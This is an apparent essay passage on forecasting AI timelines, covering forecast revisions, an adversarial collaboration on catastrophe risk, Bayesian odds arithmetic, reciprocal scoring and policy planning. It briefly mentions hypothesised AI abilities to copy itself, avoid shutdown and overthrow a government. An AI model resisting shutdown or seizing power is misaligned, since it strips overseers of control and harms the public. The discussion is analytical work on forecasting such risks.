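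The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough for readers to start examining the changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, partly because of METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, the whole team came to believe that AI would probably be able to replace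 a company's human researchers in 2027. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was about 2030.

Since these dates moved in both directions, the forecasters don't seem to have been moving slowly towards a conclusion they already expected. But it is hard to tell from a few revisions whether the November change was too large. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz thought that many people had changed their dates too much in response to METR, and that they were partly catching up on evidence they should have used earlier.

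Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over five years. They consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. However, everyone using these methods was watching the same AI systems improve, so the methods may be less independent than they seem. Repeated moves in the same direction may also mean that forecasters reacted too slowly each time.

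### Looking for a result that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with 11 on each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

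For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason their estimates changed. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

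The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

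Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the disagreement on average. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points, and the answer would close 1.2 of those. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities, which people often argue about, weren't strong cruxes.

Simple arithmetic limits how far any one result can move a confident sceptic. Let $R$ be the catastrophe and $C$ the warning sign. Since $R$ and $C$ together can't be more likely than $R$ alone,

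$$P(R \mid C) \le \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the warning sign a 10% chance. Seeing the sign can raise their estimate to at most 1.2%. A sign could raise it to 20% only if they gave that sign less than about a 0.6% chance of appearing, so they wouldn't expect to see it. The institute makes the related point that if people could expect one question to resolve most of a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

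Both sides also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible if they will have studied the evidence, but a group can then keep its view while each member waits for the others to change theirs.

The current dispute over an intelligence explosion has a clearer crux. Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI could improve itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data, and so fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against such an explosion. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each improvement in AI will speed up research by less than the one before. The economists Luis Garicano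 and Alex Imas argue that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, because each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Patel replies that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has done best, since persistence and combining known ideas achieve a lot in both.

Researchers can ask in advance what evidence would settle such arguments, because a result is harder to explain away if people have already agreed on what it would mean. In a pilot survey, for example, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results.

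Some questions divide forecasters but don't help us judge their AGI dates. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028. Yet their AGI dates were only three years apart, both around mid-century. If AI reaches this benchmark in 2028, the superforecasters will have been more accurate about it, but that will be only weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive before 2050.

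### How far a result should move the odds

Once two forecasters have said how likely each considers some earlier event, a reader can calculate what the event should do to their credibility:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result if view A is right})}{P(\text{result if view B is right})}$$

Suppose a reader finds a fast timeline and a slow one equally credible, so the odds are 1 to 1. Some indicator has a 60% chance of occurring by the end of next year under the fast timeline and a 30% chance under the slow one. If it occurs, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the fast timeline, which is a probability of 67%. If it doesn't, the odds become 0.4 to 0.7, and the probability of the fast timeline falls to 36%.

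Five such indicators might seem to give odds of $2^5$, or 32 to 1, if all of them occur. But AI indicators usually share a cause, such as a general speed-up in progress. Imagine that both views agree that each indicator has an 80% chance if progress speeds up and a 20% chance if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether progress will speed up, with the fast view giving this a chance of two in three and the slow view one in six. Each indicator still has a 60% chance on the fast view and 30% on the slow one. The chance of all five is

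$$\text{fast: } \tfrac{2}{3}(0.8)^5 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2)^5 \approx 0.219 \qquad \text{slow: } \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8)^5 + \tfrac{5}{6}(0.2)^5 \approx 0.055$$

The odds are therefore about 4 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. A hundred more indicators wouldn't raise them, because five are enough to establish that progress has sped up, and that was only four times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one. Real indicators fall somewhere between these two cases. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it didn't measure how its cruxes were correlated, so it can't say how participants should react in 2030 if several resolve the same way.

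The same calculation works for Kokotajlo and Erdil if we take their chances of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 50% and 20%. If one happens, a reader who had found them equally credible should favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. If 2029 begins without one, Kokotajlo's credibility should fall from 50% to 38%. Mowshowitz expects some people to call such forecasters discredited if 2027 is uneventful, and argues that they should lose only some credibility, since events come later than a well-calibrated median half the time. The arithmetic supports this for a 50% forecast, but the credibility of someone who had said 95% would fall to about 6%.

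Erdil also told Patel that by next year he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are easy to check, but they don't distinguish well between his forecast and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so he should also expect AI to beat the games. If AI fails at them, both men will have been too optimistic, Kokotajlo probably more so.

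### Paying forecasters to predict one another

When a forecast can't be checked for decades, researchers can grade it against other people's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows.

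Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another team's estimate is meant to reward honest work, because a skilled forecaster will expect the other team to be looking for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people make when they have to coordinate without talking. If you have to match a stranger's estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century, your own best estimate is a natural answer to give.

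Other outcomes can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if all three give the same answer to that question. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a careful model. Nobody gains by being the only one to switch, so each of these outcomes is stable. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always does the careful work, they have to do it too, as long as the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

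Karger and colleagues ran an experiment on questions that later resolved, randomly assigning some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and their answers converged. The first study is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but it can't show that their answers would be accurate for events 20 years away, where trying hard may not be enough.

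Reciprocal scoring fails when forecasters can predict the other team's bias. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's test scores. A participant who had foreseen those scores would have won more by submitting similarly low forecasts than by submitting accurate ones.

Private information causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has seen unreleased results and privately expects AGI in 2029, but thinks the other team will say 2045. The engineer earns most by saying 2045. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that somebody on the other side will probably have the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. But 50 outsiders can all lack access to a company's confidential results, and much of the best evidence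 about AI timelines is private. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, used data that the public can't see.

The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer is also doubtful for AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A forecaster may then have little idea what the other team will say, so the safest answer is one near the middle of what experts have already published.

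Readers can also easily mistake forecasts of what people will say for forecasts of what will happen. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, the institute revised its report after an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict one another's views. The institute's AGI date is also a forecast of opinion, since it depends on when most of the panel will agree.

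### Forecasts that change what they predict

AI forecasts can affect the people who build and regulate AI, whereas Machta's forecast had no obvious effect on the rising level of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI would be able to replace human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, they urged companies to pause or slow their work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He also called for a pause.

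If a forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown and a pause follows, a fair grader should annul the forecast instead of marking it wrong, because the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. But an annulled forecast can't be used to judge the forecaster's skill. People may also disagree about whether a small delay counts as "substantial".

A forecaster who wants to give an unconditional probability has to allow for its effect on readers. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2030 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if governments pause development. Suppose also that the chance of a pause equals whatever probability forecasters announce. If they announce 60%, the real chance falls to

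$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

If they then announce 30%, governments worry less and the real chance rises to 45%. Only an announcement of 40% would be accurate. Nobody knows how governments would really respond, so publishing the two conditional forecasts is more useful.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI progress increasingly shape investment in AI. A forecast of rapid progress may attract money for computing power, which makes rapid progress more likely.

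### Planning without an agreed date

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that planners shouldn't wait for forecasters to agree. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, even though they disagree about its probability. The researchers want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way, as a source of scenarios to prepare for, including ones in which AGI arrives within a few years.

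They also recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. Their examples include AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second could happen quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing, so a government using this trigger would need resolution criteria as careful as those for any forecasting question. It would also need to check often. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives this decade.

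The report recommends basing safety measures on what AI can do, and basing help for workers on job losses and productivity changes that are already observable. A government can then prepare for some consequences without choosing between forecasts of 2030 and 2045.

Another recommendation is to ask conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different investment policy, but these need careful wording. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Someone who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one in a bad outbreak. Similarly, governments might pause AI only if it was already advancing alarmingly fast, so forecasters might predict more capable AI in futures with a pause. To avoid this confusion, questioners can ask what would happen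 if a government imposed the pause immediately, with everything else unchanged.

Planning for scenarios doesn't remove the need for probabilities, though. Tetlock and colleagues made this objection in a 2022 reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, a critic of superforecasting. They agreed that society should prepare more for disasters, but pointed out that serious preparation soon becomes very expensive. Nobody can prepare fully for every threat, and choosing which to take seriously requires at least an implicit judgment of how likely each one is. Even calling a scenario "plausible", as RAND does, means judging that it isn't too unlikely to consider.

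How precise the probability has to be depends on the decision. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

$$\text{probability of the event} > \frac{\text{cost of the precaution}}{\text{loss it would prevent}}$$

Suppose a security measure costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of damage if there is an intelligence explosion before 2029. It is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both support it. If it costs $14 billion instead, the threshold is 35%, and they should disagree.

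Their actual positions fit this pattern. Patel reports that they agreed either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, which would require giving up far more than planning would, while Kokotajlo wants companies to pause or slow down now.
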